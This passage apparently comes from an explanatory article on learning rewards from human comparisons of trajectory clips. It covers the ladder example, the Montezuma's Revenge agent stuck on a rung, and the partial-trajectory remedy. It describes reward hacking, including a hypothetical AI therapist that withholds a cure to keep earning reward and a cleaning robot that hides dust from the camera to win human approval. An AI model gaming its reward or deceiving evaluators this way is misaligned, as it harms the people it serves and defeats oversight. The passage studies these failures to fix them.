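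Marklund and colleagues prove that this can be disastrous, even though it might seem harmless or even useful because it encourages the agent to do what a person would do on the way to the goal. Their example has three states, which we can picture as the ground, the top of a ladder and a treasure. At each step, an agent on the ground has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the top of the ladder. Each step there gives a reward of −1. The agent can then go on to the treasure, which gives a reward of 100, before returning to the ground.

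A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. An agent that stays on the ladder earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. But the ladder's *value* is about 97 higher than the ground's, because the treasure is one step away. Suppose the learned reward is 97 per cent true reward and 3 per cent value.

| | Stay on the ladder | Keep going to the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| **True reward per step** | −1 | 0.97 |
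| **Learned reward per step** | 1.94 | 1.00 |

The agent stays on the ladder forever. With these numbers, a share of just over 2 per cent is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share, however small, has the same effect if the treasure is rare enough and large enough. They also prove that the standard method can learn much more than a small share. If people judge by reward plus expected future reward, and the clips compare single moves from the same starting state, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function, apart from a constant.

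The shaping rewards of Ng, Harada and Russell avoid this problem because they depend on the change in potential, so an agent that stays where it is gains nothing. With the mistaken reward, the agent gains at every step it spends in a promising state. The agent on the ladder also has nothing like an animal's set points to make it leave.

The ladder is also a real case from 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung, where its learned reward was high, and stayed there. The theorems cover only the three-state world, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general proof to later work. They expect trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit the real goal but can easily return to a promising stage before it. For example, an AI therapist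 for compulsive hand-washing might earn its learned reward each time a patient resists washing for a minute. Curing the patient would end those rewards, so the therapist might never move on to longer periods.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, had already proposed a remedy. They score each clip as

the rewards during the clip + *V*(final state),

where *V* is whatever the person expects to follow. The program learns the rewards and *V* together. It can separate them because *V* counts only for the state where a clip ends, while the reward counts for every state the agent passes through before that. A clip that ends on the ladder gets credit for the treasure to come, but one in which the agent climbs up and comes back down does not.

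The person's expectations do not have to be correct. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 by 5 grid. One understood the grid. The other wrongly believed that a robot leaving one side would reappear on the opposite side, and so thought every corner was close to the goal. The two made different choices, but the program recovered the same reward from both. With clips of only three squares, it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, where the true reward ranges from 0 to 1.

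That error would be too large for the ladder world, where an error of 0.02 on the same scale would be enough to keep the agent on the ladder if it fell on that one state. More choices would reduce the error, as would comparing clips that end in the same place, because the person's expectations then cancel out. But real people would have to supply those choices, and the simulated people followed the formula exactly. Marklund and Van Roy find that their method also learns the wrong reward if people instead judge each move by how far it falls short of the best move and are wrong about how the world works.

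In this method, the correction comes from a person judging what happened in the clip, so it fails when the person can't see what happened. Suppose a cleaning robot pushes dust under a carpet, and the camera shows only a spotless room. The person will choose that clip over one in which another robot is still sweeping. Separating reward from expectation does not help, because the person believes the floor is clean.
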